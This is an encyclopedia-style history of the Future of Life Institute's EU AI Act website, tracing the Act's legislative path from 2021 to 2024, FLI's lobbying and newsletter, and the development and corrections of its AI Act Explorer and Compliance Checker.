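# History of artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website on the EU AI Act

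## 2021: the Commission's proposal, FLI's new Brussels team and the first pages

artificialintelligenceact.eu is a free website about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, has run the site since 2021 and uses it to publish the text of the law, summaries, timelines and tools for organisations that may have duties under the Act.

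When FLI built the site, the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 21 April 2021. *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission's press release that day, called it the first-ever legal framework on AI. In a short legal note, *European Commission*, Ó Fathaigh (2021) counted 108 pages and 85 articles in the proposal.

The draft based its rules on what people use an AI system for and how much harm that use could do. The Commission wanted to ban government-run social scoring, two forms of manipulation and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Companies could sell systems for high-risk uses, such as scanning CVs and ranking job applicants, if they met a list of legal requirements. For a smaller set of systems, the only duty was transparency. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, would have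 to make clear to people that they were talking to a machine. The draft placed no new duties on all other systems, which the Commission took to be the vast majority of AI. Engineers Ireland's *Commission proposes new rules and actions for excellence and trust* gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

That makes four levels, the same number that 114 civil society organisations (2021) counted when they called the scheme dysfunctional that November. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the text of the site's home page, lists three. It leaves out the transparency duties and describes anything neither banned nor high-risk as largely unregulated. This is a fair simplification for a newcomer, though the transparency duties are the part of the draft that most people would encounter.

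### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal has no legal force. EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) lists the AI bill under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard route, which requires the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament to agree on the same text. Each examines the proposal and may amend it. There can be up to three rounds, called readings, but according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at the first.

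They pass so early because most of the bargaining happens outside the formal readings. Council and Parliament each settle on a position, in effect its own amended version of the bill, and then send negotiators to closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues, to agree on a single text. The Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) put the share of first-reading agreements at 89% for the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term and 86% for the next, and attributed the record 89% to trilogues.

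Once both bodies have formally adopted the text, the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. It has legal effect only from its date of application, which can be later to give governments time to prepare, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024).

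This matters for the site because the procedure produces several versions of the same law. During negotiations there are Commission, Council and Parliament versions, plus the compromise drafts that circulate in between. Anyone asking in those years what the AI Act would require first had to know which version they meant.

### FLI comes to Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American organisation that gives grants, does educational outreach and tries to influence policy. Before 2021 it was best known in AI policy for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines that came out of a workshop it organised in 2017. It had also taken an interest in EU rules before it had anyone in Brussels. Its *Additional Comments on European Commision White Paper on AI* (2020), a response to the discussion document that preceded the bill, argued that European rules had to look ahead and adapt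 to future technical improvements. FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* says that the institute also published an open letter from leading European AI researchers before the draft came out.

In 2021 FLI hired two people for its EU work, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. Most of the recorded information about the early team comes from *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread that they opened on 31 January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about long-term AI risk. They wrote there that the Brussels work began in May 2021.

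Brakel, FLI's Director of European Policy, came from diplomacy. He had worked at the Dutch embassy in Iraq and on Middle East policy in The Hague. Uuk, a policy researcher with a degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, had more experience with AI. He had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI, worked on a World Economic Forum project about AI and the economy, and supported European policy research at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The site's first posts carried Uuk's name.

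The team had two priorities, a stronger AI Act and a treaty on autonomous weapons. Brakel and Uuk worked on the Act mainly with the EU institutions, but took the treaty to national governments because the EU has little say over security. They said they were spending time on the Act because it was the first AI law proposed by a major regulator, and regulators elsewhere might follow it. Asked about the biggest bottleneck in EU AI policy, they answered that very few people worked on the issues FLI cared about. They were using the thread partly to recruit a third team member.

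Elsewhere in the thread, they described the first priority as reducing the "(existential)" risk of increasingly powerful AI. The corresponding line on the site's *About us* page, by the Future of Life Institute, is about promoting the beneficial development of AI. The difference may reflect the audience or a later edit, since the page also gives both men job titles they did not yet have in January 2022.

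### What FLI wanted changed

FLI lobbied on the bill before it had a website about it. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021, two days before the Commission closed a public consultation that drew 304 submissions, by the count in FLI's *Historic Timeline*. Brakel filed FLI's feedback with the Commission.

Manipulation came near the top of the paper's ten recommendations. The Commission's draft banned manipulative systems only where they were likely to cause someone physical or psychological harm. FLI wanted to ban any AI manipulation that damages fundamental rights or seriously distorts human decisions, according to Eryk (2021) in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*. It also wanted the ban to cover addictive advertising technology. FLI returned to the subject in January 2022 with a separate paper, Future of Life Institute (2022), and in an op-ed for the news site EURACTIV,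 which Brakel and Uuk described as a call to count harm to society as well as to individuals.

FLI's second request concerned how the law would classify systems. The draft based a system's duties on its stated purpose. FLI objected that this would not work for systems with many purposes, citing GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. The course notes in *Literature note on Future of Life* record the paper's evidence that GPT-3 was biased, as it tended to complete sentences about Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. A fault like that carries over into products built on the model, so FLI asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Eryk gave a simpler example: the draft would regulate an AI system when it graded students, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

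By autumn the demand was more specific. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) reported that Politico had highlighted two of FLI's key recommendations. One was the wider manipulation ban. The other, made more than a year before ChatGPT's release, was to put large language models on the high-risk list, so that developers would have to screen them for safety flaws and bias before selling them.

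In the rest of the paper, FLI asked for a right to legal action for people affected by AI decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and more ambitious "sandboxes", in which firms can try out new services without fear of penalties. It also wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the draft would create to help apply the rules, to be able to change the Act on its own. *Literature note on Future of Life* argues that this would give the board too much power, and it is hard to disagree, since few legislators would let an expert board rewrite their statute. Another set of course notes, filed as *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, raises a better objection to the central proposal. Nobody can list in advance all the misuses of a system that can do almost anything, so a "complete" assessment may be impossible for the systems FLI had in mind.

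### When the site went live

The site's launch date has to be inferred from indirect evidence, because no launch announcement or domain registration date has turned up. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2026), an automated check from April 2026, lists the domain's age as unavailable but labels it newly registered, although it had been registered for more than four years. Even a registration date would only give the earliest possible launch date, because people often buy a domain well before they put anything on it.

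The earliest traces are two posts under Uuk's name. *AI Act timeline* (Uuk, 2021) is dated 24 August 2021, and *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021) followed three days later. Only the headlines, byline and dates remain, in a page design from 2026.

The August dates are good evidence that Uuk was preparing pages by then, but they don't establish that the site launched on 24 August. Publishing software dates a post to the day its author marks it as published, or to any other day the author enters. The site may still be behind a password or on a test address, or it may be online but unknown outside the office. Dates on FLI's main website can be similarly uninformative. The *Archives* entry for Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI in 2014, is dated 28 September 2021, as are those for several other researchers, evidently because somebody loaded a batch of profiles that day.

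FLI's newsletters help narrow down when the website launched. The summer issue opened with the AI Act and sent readers to the position paper, but didn't mention a website. Its web page is dated 28 September, but Eryk must have written most of it earlier, because it advertises a job at Cambridge with a deadline of 20 September. It also reports the rain that fell at the summit of Greenland on 14 August. The omission therefore suggests that the site was not yet public at some point between the middle of August and 20 September. An omission is usually weak evidence, but this one counts for a bit more because an issue that led with the Act was the obvious place to link to a public site about it.

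In the next issue, Gilgallon linked to "the dedicated website we recently launched" for readers who wanted to learn more about the Act. The issue's web page is dated 10 December 2021, which is misleading in the same way, because it advertised fellowships with application deadlines of 29 October and 5 November. The text is therefore from October at the latest. It is probably from early October, because Gilgallon also wrote that a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons had taken place "last week", and that session ended on 1 October.

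This evidence best fits a launch in September or the first days of October 2021. A late August launch is also possible, but it would mean that FLI waited some weeks before telling its own subscribers.

A spring 2024 copy of the home page of the Future of Life Institute's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* still included a statement that Brazil's Congress had passed an AI bill "in late September 2021" and that the Senate had yet to vote on it. FLI could not have written this in August, so it was still working on the home page around the time of the October newsletter or later.

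### The first version

FLI has updated the site by adding to it, often without removing old sentences, so pages from 2024 and later contain passages that made sense only in 2021. These passages give a fair idea of what early visitors found.

The site included the bill itself. The Future of Life Institute's page *The Act Texts*, which now offers the final law, still has the Commission's 2021 draft for download at the bottom, along with a summary presentation by the Commission, and the title of Uuk's post of 27 August suggests that the site had a page of this kind then. The post of 24 August points to a timeline. If its entries matched those now in the institute's list of milestones, the timeline was short and covered the proposal in April, an online conference that Slovenia hosted in July while it held the Council's rotating presidency, and in August the end of the consultation and a study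 for the Parliament on biometric techniques.

The home page explained the bill to people with no background in it. Under the heading "Why should you care?", FLI pointed out that AI already affects what people see online and how doctors diagnose cancer. It compared the Act to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law of 2018 that companies far outside Europe ended up following, and cited the Brazilian bill as a sign that the Act might be having a similar influence abroad. Brakel and Uuk gave a similar reason for working on the Act.

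On the about page, FLI offers "up-to-date developments and analyses" of the proposed law. The word "proposed" suggests that this sentence dates from the early site, although FLI later changed the job titles below it. In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk described the site's aim as providing easily accessible information. They listed the site among their EU work, between the position paper and FLI's feedback on AI liability. On the about page, FLI also invites questions about its own recommendations as well as about the Act. FLI put its name on the site and gave its number in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy.

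The site had no interactive tools yet and little need for them, since it had only one draft to present. A second draft followed on 29 November 2021, when the Council presidency shared a first compromise text with major changes to the provisions on social scoring, biometric recognition and high-risk uses. Two days later, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoş Tudorache of Romania were named as the members of the Parliament who would lead its side of the negotiations.

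## 2022 and 2023: following the negotiations

France took over the Council's rotating presidency in January 2022 and worked through the bill in batches. It sent the other governments new wording for Articles 8 to 15 on 13 January, for Articles 16 to 29 on 3 February and for Articles 40 to 52 on 15 February, and continued with other articles into May. In April, for example, anyone who wanted the latest Council wording had to piece it together from the Commission's original, a Slovenian compromise on the first seven articles and several French files. A consolidated text came only on 15 June, two weeks before the French term ended. Czechia then wrote four more proposals between July and October.

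These dates come from *Documents*, the page of the site where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered the drafts. It lists 20 Council papers from November 2021 to November 2022 and 16 from the Parliament's committees, the last from June 2023. FLI credits the collection to Kai Zenner, head of office for Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, and says it copied Zenner's documents to its own site for easy access.

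FLI was probably posting copies of documents on the Act by May 2022. The site's copy of the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), a 67-page paper from March, is in an upload folder labelled May 2022. FLI wrote the introduction to the documents page later, probably in early 2024, since it wrote there that the Act would "likely" appear in the Official Journal between May and July. It also misdated the Commission's proposal to April 2022, a year late.

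The site's timeline grew over the same months, with twelve entries for 2022 compared with six for 2021. They cover the Parliament as well as the Council, including the lead committees' first joint discussion on 25 January, the draft report by Benifei and Tudorache on 20 April, and the 1 June deadline for the political groups' amendments, of which there were thousands. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have written at least some of the entries as events happened. The entry for 3 February continues "Later, the French Presidency has circulated another compromise text", which reads like an update added a couple of weeks afterwards. The two pages are not always consistent. FLI dates the legal affairs committee's adoption of its opinion to 5 September on one page and 12 September on the other, perhaps because the second is the date of the written document.

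The site also included analyses, and its menu still had an "Analyses" page in 2026, next to "Historic Documents" and "Historic Timeline". But the newsletter is a better record of what FLI was reading and sharing in 2022 and 2023.

### The newsletter

Uuk wrote the EU AI Act Newsletter and published it on Substack, an email newsletter platform. Its start date has to be inferred, because neither the first issue nor its date has been found. Brakel and Uuk included the website but no newsletter when they listed their EU work on 31 January 2022. The earliest dated mention is from 18 February, when Will Jones (2022) invited readers of FLI's general monthly bulletin, *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*, to subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter". That doesn't prove an issue had gone out. The first clear sign that one had is from 3 May, when Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* that Uuk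 "continues his biweekly AI Act Newsletter" and linked to the newest edition.

Issue 19 of the newsletter covers the two weeks to 12 December 2022. If Uuk sent an issue every two weeks without a break, the first covered the two weeks to 4 April. If he began in February instead, he must have skipped about three issues, which a summer break would explain. February is more likely, since few people advertise a newsletter for six weeks before sending it.

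FLI presented the newsletter as a news service. In the May notice, Jones recommended it especially to people who missed *AI: Decoded*, the Politico newsletter that Melissa Heikkilä had just stopped writing. Uuk opened with a section called "Legislative Process", on what the EU institutions had done in the previous two weeks, and followed it with "Analyses", which summarised in one paragraph each what other organisations had published about the Act.

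*The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), for example, covers one of the main stages of the law, the Council's adoption of its position, or "general approach", on 6 December 2022. Uuk led with it and described the changes. The Council had narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and excluded systems for national security, defence and military purposes. People would have to be told when an emotion recognition system was analysing them. The Council left general-purpose AI systems, those usable for many different tasks, to implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law has passed.

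Uuk covered that last point in one sentence without comment, although FLI had campaigned on it all year, as described below. He also left out the Council's praise for its own work in its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), which included a line about having achieved "a delicate balance". Subscribers got a list of provisions and a note that talks with the Parliament could begin once the Parliament had a position too.

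The second legislative item was the Commission's draft request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on matters such as risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. The request was easy to overlook in the week of the Council vote, but such standards set out what a company has to do in practice to meet a general legal requirement.

Six analyses followed. Access Now, a digital rights group, had circulated a joint statement arguing that the Act did too little about AI in migration. The signatories wanted to ban predictive systems used to stop people from migrating, add more border technology to the high-risk list, cover the EU's own IT systems, and make authorities publish assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the draft was too broad and would accidentally classify smartphones,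 connected household devices and even boats as high-risk because they contained some AI, even if that AI had no safety function. It said buyers would pay for the extra compliance work, and it proposed specific edits to Article 6.

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted an independent AI Office, with its own staff and money, to replace the planned board. It compared this to the creation of Euratom for nuclear energy. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, summarised an event about general-purpose AI at which speakers argued that a law built on product safety does not fit systems without a single purpose. The other two items were a roadmap by the US-EU Trade and Technology Council on measuring trustworthy AI, and an overview by the company Holistic AI of the proposed fines, which went up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover for banned practices.

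Uuk summarised these without giving an opinion on them. The same email included criticism that the Act was too weak and that it was too broad, along with the article each critic wanted to change. Any influence FLI had on the contents would have come through the choice of what to summarise. Mozilla's event and the small firms' call for an AI Office were close to FLI's own views, but the Center for Data Innovation's paper was not, and one issue of the newsletter is not enough to show a pattern.

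### FLI's campaign on general-purpose AI

Uuk and his colleagues were also trying to change the outcome of the negotiations he reported on. Early in 2022 he was still working on manipulation. In a EURACTIV column that Jones described in February, he argued that the ban should cover more than "subliminal techniques", since people consciously perceive most of what an AI system shows them. From March, FLI's main demand was that the Act cover general-purpose AI.

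Max Tegmark, FLI's president, spoke by video link at a hearing in the Parliament on 21 March 2022, the institute's first appearance there. The draft at that point would have exempted general-purpose systems altogether. According to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), Tegmark asked that they at least comply with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He argued partly that if the law exempted the American or Chinese company that built a system, liability would fall on the European companies that used it in their products. He answered "clear: no" when asked, in effect, whether the draft was future-proof.

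Several other speakers agreed. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers are responsible for them even if they don't know every use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it made more sense to test a system once, at the large vendor, than at each of the many smaller firms that build on it. Jones also counted Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights among those who agreed, but in the remark he quoted, she called for duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems, including a published assessment before each use. This was compatible with FLI's request, but FLI mainly wanted duties on developers.

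On 13 May the French presidency proposed new articles, 4a to 4c, to replace the Slovenian wording. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that the articles covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and applied only some of the high-risk duties to them. Jones's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) reported the proposal under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and noted that FLI had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants just beforehand.

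That is weak evidence of influence, because the workshop was for the Parliament's staff and the new text came from the Council. FLI did have some contact on the Council side. In January, Brakel and Uuk had named France among the governments they had engaged with, and noted that it held the presidency. But Muller, Russell and others were making the same argument in public, and nothing in the record distinguishes FLI's effect from theirs. The gain was also partial, since by December the Council had settled on leaving the details to implementing acts.

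In September 2022, the Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI. FLI published a position paper on them and announced it in the *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), along with a paper on the EU's dependence on China and America.

### The team

A very small staff did all this. In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk were trying to fill a third post, EU Policy Analyst. Jones advertised it as a full-time job in Brussels, with a first deadline of 20 February. FLI didn't announce who got the job in its monthly newsletters for March, April or May, and no other record of the appointment has been found.

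The two original members, Brakel and Uuk, were later promoted. Brakel had been responsible for Europe, and the site's undated *About us* page lists him as Director of Policy, in charge of FLI's advocacy worldwide. The same page lists Uuk as EU Research Lead. He probably got that title after February 2023, because episode *139* (2023) of the podcast *AI and You* still introduced him as a policy researcher, though podcast biographies can be out of date.

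FLI was slow to remove the word "proposed", so its appearance on the same page doesn't show that both promotions happened before the law was final in 2024. The newsletter sign-up box under Uuk's 2021 post still used the word in 2026, when the Act had been in force for well over a year.

### The Parliament's position and the trilogues

The Parliament took half a year longer than the Council. Its two lead committees approved a text in May 2023. Jones (2023) covered the vote in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* under the headline "The AI Act Clears Another Hurdle!" The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, which allowed the trilogues to start (K&L Gates, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

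FLI added the adopted report to the site's documents and a single sentence to its timeline. The next timeline entry is for the final deal in December. The timeline has twelve entries for 2022 but only these two for 2023, most likely because the negotiations had moved into private meetings, which produced fewer official papers to post.

The newsletter could still follow the talks through journalists' reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #33* (Future of Life Institute) is undated but must be from early July 2023, since Spain had just taken over the Council presidency and the next trilogue was due on 18 July. Uuk relied on Luca Bertuzzi of EURACTIV for the contents of Spain's internal papers. They showed, for instance, that the Parliament wanted to oblige every country to set up a sandbox for testing AI, while the Council preferred to keep this voluntary and had firm support from eight countries.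 Uuk relied on Pieter Haeck of Politico for news of a Belgian plan to turn an EU centre in Seville into an expert body on algorithms. This coverage was useful to people outside the negotiations, but subscribers had to trust both the two reporters and Uuk's summary of their work.

The first item under "Analyses" in issue 33 was FLI's position for the trilogues, which Uuk introduced as the work of "The Future of Life Institute (where I work)". FLI supported the Parliament's decision to put most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI. It wanted the definition of general-purpose AI to include both generative AI and foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It also wanted providers to be required to check who their customers were and let a third party assess their systems. FLI opposed letting providers escape their duties by declaring that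 nobody may use a system for high-risk purposes, and it asked for an AI Office to coordinate enforcement.

Uuk then summarised the views of people who wanted nearly the opposite. The German AI Association asked for lighter duties on foundation models, in proportion to the risk of each use, and a shorter high-risk list. Executives from 150 businesses, including Siemens and Heineken, warned in an open letter that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Uuk included Tudorache's reply that the executives had not read the text and were reacting to "a few aggressive lobbyists". The disclosure was brief but clear, and opponents got as much space as FLI, although FLI came first.

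Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) describes how the same dispute, over foundation models and general-purpose AI, stalled the talks until people doubted that the negotiators could finish before the end of Spain's presidency, or even before the European elections of June 2024. The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 9 December 2023, after what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls three-day "marathon" talks.

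The agreement covered general-purpose AI, as FLI had asked since 2021. According to Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*, providers would have to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The providers would do these assessments themselves, which was weaker than the third-party assessments in FLI's July position. FLI recorded the deal in one line on its timeline. It had no final text to post yet. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) noted that technical discussions on the wording were continuing.

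## December 2023 to July 2024: the final text, the Explorer and the Compliance Checker

After the December 2023 deal, FLI used its last newsletter of the year, *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), to send readers to the site for updates on the Act's final stages.

The text first became public on 22 January 2024, when an 892-page table comparing the institutions' versions leaked online, followed by a 258-page consolidated text, as the law firm White & Case reported in *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024). The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the agreed text on 2 February, and the Parliament's two lead committees did so on 13 February, according to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). FLI prematurely told its subscribers that the ambassadors had "formally adopted" the Act, which only the full Parliament and the Council could do.

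The Parliament voted for the law on 13 March, with 523 members in favour, 46 against and 49 abstaining, according to a press release reproduced in the blog post *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024). Lawyers and linguists then corrected the wording, a step described in *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU member states* (2024), by the Irish music rights organisation IMRO. Their corrected version, which the Parliament called a corrigendum, is dated 19 April. The Council adopted the law on 21 May and the Official Journal published it on 12 July, according to Springlex's copy of the regulation (2024). It entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August.

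### The AI Act Explorer

In early 2024 FLI added the AI Act Explorer, a browsable and searchable edition of the law. Readers can open any article, annex or recital and share a link to it. The law's 180 recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start that explain its purpose. FLI rebuilt the tool in 2026. The European Commission now has its own Explorer and Compliance Checker, which it describes in *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*.

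The Explorer's launch date has to be inferred, but it probably falls between 22 January and 15 February 2024. CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, introduced the tool to its readers on 21 February. CEPIC's *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the Explorer's contents as the complete final draft of 21 January. That draft leaked on 22 January, so FLI is unlikely to have launched the tool before then. FLI must have launched it by 15 February, when it logged the first correction.

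FLI's newsletters fit those dates. *The Year of Fake* (2024), from around the end of January, doesn't mention the Explorer. *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, from late February, announces a "new" tool for navigating "all 280 pages" of the Act and notes that Politico had mentioned it. The first half of February is therefore the best guess for the Explorer's launch.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept a changelog at the bottom of the AI Act Explorer's main page, with six entries from 15 February to 24 July 2024. On 15 February, FLI fixed an error in Recital 8a, linking to an explanation by a reader, Aleksandr Tiulkanov, and updated the definition of the AI Office.

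FLI made much larger changes on 26 February. It added the chapter divisions, eleven missing articles, nine missing recitals and a missing point in Article 2, and relabelled Recital 33 as 33a. So the draft was incomplete when CEPIC described it as complete five days earlier. One of the missing articles was Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. FLI may have put the definitions on the wrong page, since the entry of 15 February places one of them in Article 2. Seven other missing articles, numbered between 68f and 68m, probably became Articles 88 to 94, on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models. In a tool like this, a missing article is a worse fault than a misprint, because readers can't easily tell when one is missing.

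The missing recitals had labels such as "60i+1" and "80z+1", which makes their omission easier to understand. Negotiators had inserted new provisions between old ones for almost three years without renumbering the rest. The Parliament renumbered everything in the text it adopted on 13 March. FLI renamed and reordered the Explorer's contents to match on 11 April, and updated the internal references and links on 16 April. Between those two updates, a cross-reference could still give a number that now belonged to a different provision.

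The Explorer now used the names and numbers of 13 March but kept the wording of 2 February, with some later additions and fixes. In a copy of *The AI Act Explorer* from the second half of April, FLI admitted that the content no longer matched any official draft exactly and was "a hybrid of multiple drafts". It asked readers to report any important updates it had missed. The warning was candid, but it was near the bottom of the page, below the list of recitals, and the introduction at the top still described the text as the full final draft of 2 February.

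FLI solved the problem on 2 May by replacing everything with the corrected text of 19 April. In a notice in that month's copy of *The AI Act Explorer*, it told readers that the content was "unlikely to change any further". On 18 May the blog that had reproduced the Parliament's press release recommended the tool in *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024). The blog gave the length of the English text as 458 pages, including annexes, and joked, more or less, that people might need AI to understand the Act.

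The last changelog entry is from 24 July, when FLI switched to the Official Journal text, twelve days after its publication and eight days before the law entered into force. FLI calls this the "Official Journal version of 13 June 2024", which can mislead, since 13 June is the date of the regulation, which the Journal published a month later. FLI also left some older wording in place and still tells readers that the Act has "12 main titles", although the final law is divided into chapters.

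### From Article 52c to Article 53

FLI had campaigned for duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These duties were in Article 52c of the provisional agreement until the renumbering. The search company Algolia put that version online in an unofficial edition, Algolia's *AI Act*, so readers can easily compare the old wording.

Algolia's *Article 52c* contains the December deal's duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and adds a fourth, to give information to companies that build on the model. Only the copyright and training-data duties apply to free and open models, unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

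The article had its odd number because the negotiators had put the new rules between Articles 52 and 53 of the Commission's draft. The next article, on providers' representatives in the EU, was 52ca. Other references were still placeholders. The technical documentation had to cover the items in "Annex XX", and the information for other companies had to cover those in "Annex XY". The codes of practice that providers could follow came under "Article E".

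In the Explorer, Article 52c became Article 53 on 11 April, and the two annexes became XI and XII. In the Commission's 2021 draft, Article 53 had covered sandboxes for testing AI, which are now in Article 57. Anyone who searched for "Article 53" using notes from 2022 would have found a different subject. The web addresses changed too, so links saved before April may have stopped working or led to another article.

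FLI later added information around the legal text. Its *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* attaches the definition of "AI Office" to the term where it occurs, so readers don't have to look it up in Article 3. The line "Comes into force 2 August 2025" appears above the first paragraph. Strictly, the whole Act came into force in 2024, and this article began to apply in August 2025. The mistake is minor because the line still gives readers the date they need.

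### Who helped

FLI built the Explorer partly with material from others. It again credits the parliamentary aide Kai Zenner for his list of documents, and also for a matrix that matches each article with the recitals that explain it. It credits Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, for summaries of the articles, which it describes as AI-generated. The Japanese company Citadel AI supplied translations. The copies from April and May 2024 don't include these credits, so FLI may have added at least some of this material later.

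In those spring copies, FLI asked people to send feedback to Uuk, whose title was EU Research Lead by December 2023, according to the newsletter. Later copies list Taylor Jones as the contact (not Will Jones, who wrote FLI's newsletters). His FLI staff profile, *Taylor Jones*, gives his job as Design & Web Manager, responsible for updating and improving all of FLI's websites, and says he has a degree in graphic design. Neither man is presented as a lawyer, which makes outside corrections like Tiulkanov's more valuable.

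### The Compliance Checker

FLI built its other tool, the Compliance Checker, before the Explorer. It is a questionnaire that organisations can use to find out which duties under the Act may apply to them. In introducing the Checker on the home page, FLI wrote that the Act was still in negotiations and that there were "three positions with different proposals". This was true only between the Parliament's vote in June 2023 and the December deal, so the Checker dates from the second half of 2023, or slightly earlier if FLI wrote the introduction after launching it.

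FLI aimed the tool at small European companies and startups. They had reason to want it, because smaller firms in particular faced legal uncertainty, according to *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (Bathke, 2023). FLI suggested that even a company with no duties under the Act might choose to follow it to look more trustworthy. It warned that the tool was a simplification and a work in progress, and that FLI had been "selective" among the three positions to keep the form easy to use. This was probably unavoidable, but it meant a company's result in 2023 depended partly on which position FLI had picked for each question.

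According to the changelog in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, FLI first updated the form to the "final draft" on 11 March 2024, three months after the deal. On 26 March it fixed a bug that had stopped the form from showing deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) any of their obligations. It is unclear how long the bug had been there.

A user fills in the form separately for each AI system. In the version that other websites can embed, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, the first question is whether the system meets the Act's definition of AI, which the form quotes in full. The second is what kind of entity the organisation is, such as a provider (which develops a system) or a deployer. An organisation with more than one role has to complete the form once for each. The results box shows only "Incomplete" until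 the user has answered every question.

Suppose a shop in Spain buys software that ranks job applicants. The rest of its path can be worked out roughly from the changelog and the Act:

- The shop answers that the software is an AI system and that it is a deployer.
- It then gets questions about high-risk uses. Recruitment is one of them. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but not if a system profiles individuals, as software that assesses applicants normally does.
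- The shop is in the EU, so the Act covers it.
- The form asks about an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. This duty mainly concerns public bodies and companies that provide public services, so the shop would probably not have it.
- The result is a list of the duties of high-risk deployers, plus the duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI.

The software's developer would choose "provider" and get a longer list, including risk management, technical documentation and a design that allows human oversight. The shop could also legally become a provider if it put its own name on the software or substantially changed it. FLI moved the high-risk questions much earlier in the form on 1 April 2025 to identify such cases sooner.

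That revision was the first entry in the changelog for more than a year, and FLI made many others in the same month. On 15 April 2025 it added the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February but was missing from the tool. It also stopped treating a foreign provider's authorised representative as the provider itself. On 25 April it added a question for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The delay is odd because FLI had lobbied hard for rules on such models, though few of the small firms it built the tool for would ever train one. In July 2025 it stopped showing importers and distributors obligations that apply only to high-risk systems when their system was not high-risk.

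Tomas Bueno Momcilovic, a researcher at the German institute Fortiss, stress-tested the form's logic. FLI also publishes the full logic as a PDF flowchart, so anyone can check how an answer leads to a result. It recommends that users get professional legal advice and follow national guidance, and says it is not affiliated with the EU. It stores answers only if a user asks for the results by email.

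The form is also limited because users must classify their own systems. FLI's FAQ cites a study in which appliedAI, a German AI initiative, classified 18% of 106 business AI systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the other 40% unclear. A company with an unclear system can use the form to find out which question it has to answer, but it must still work out the answer itself.

Some of those frequently asked questions also have outdated answers. After July 2025, FLI still gave the maximum fine as €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a figure from the Parliament's 2023 position. The agreed text set the maximum at €35 million or 7%, as IMRO reported in early 2024. FLI still referred small firms to Article 55 for support measures that are now in Article 62. However, it had updated the answer on the same page about when the Act came into force.

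### The home page in spring 2024

By spring 2024 the two tools were at the top of the home page. The Future of Life Institute invited visitors to browse the full text in the Explorer or to "discover how the AI Act will affect you in 10 minutes" with the Checker. Below them, the older introduction still described the Act as "a proposed European regulation", and the 2023 note about negotiations and three positions still presented the text as under negotiation, although the institutions had since agreed on it.

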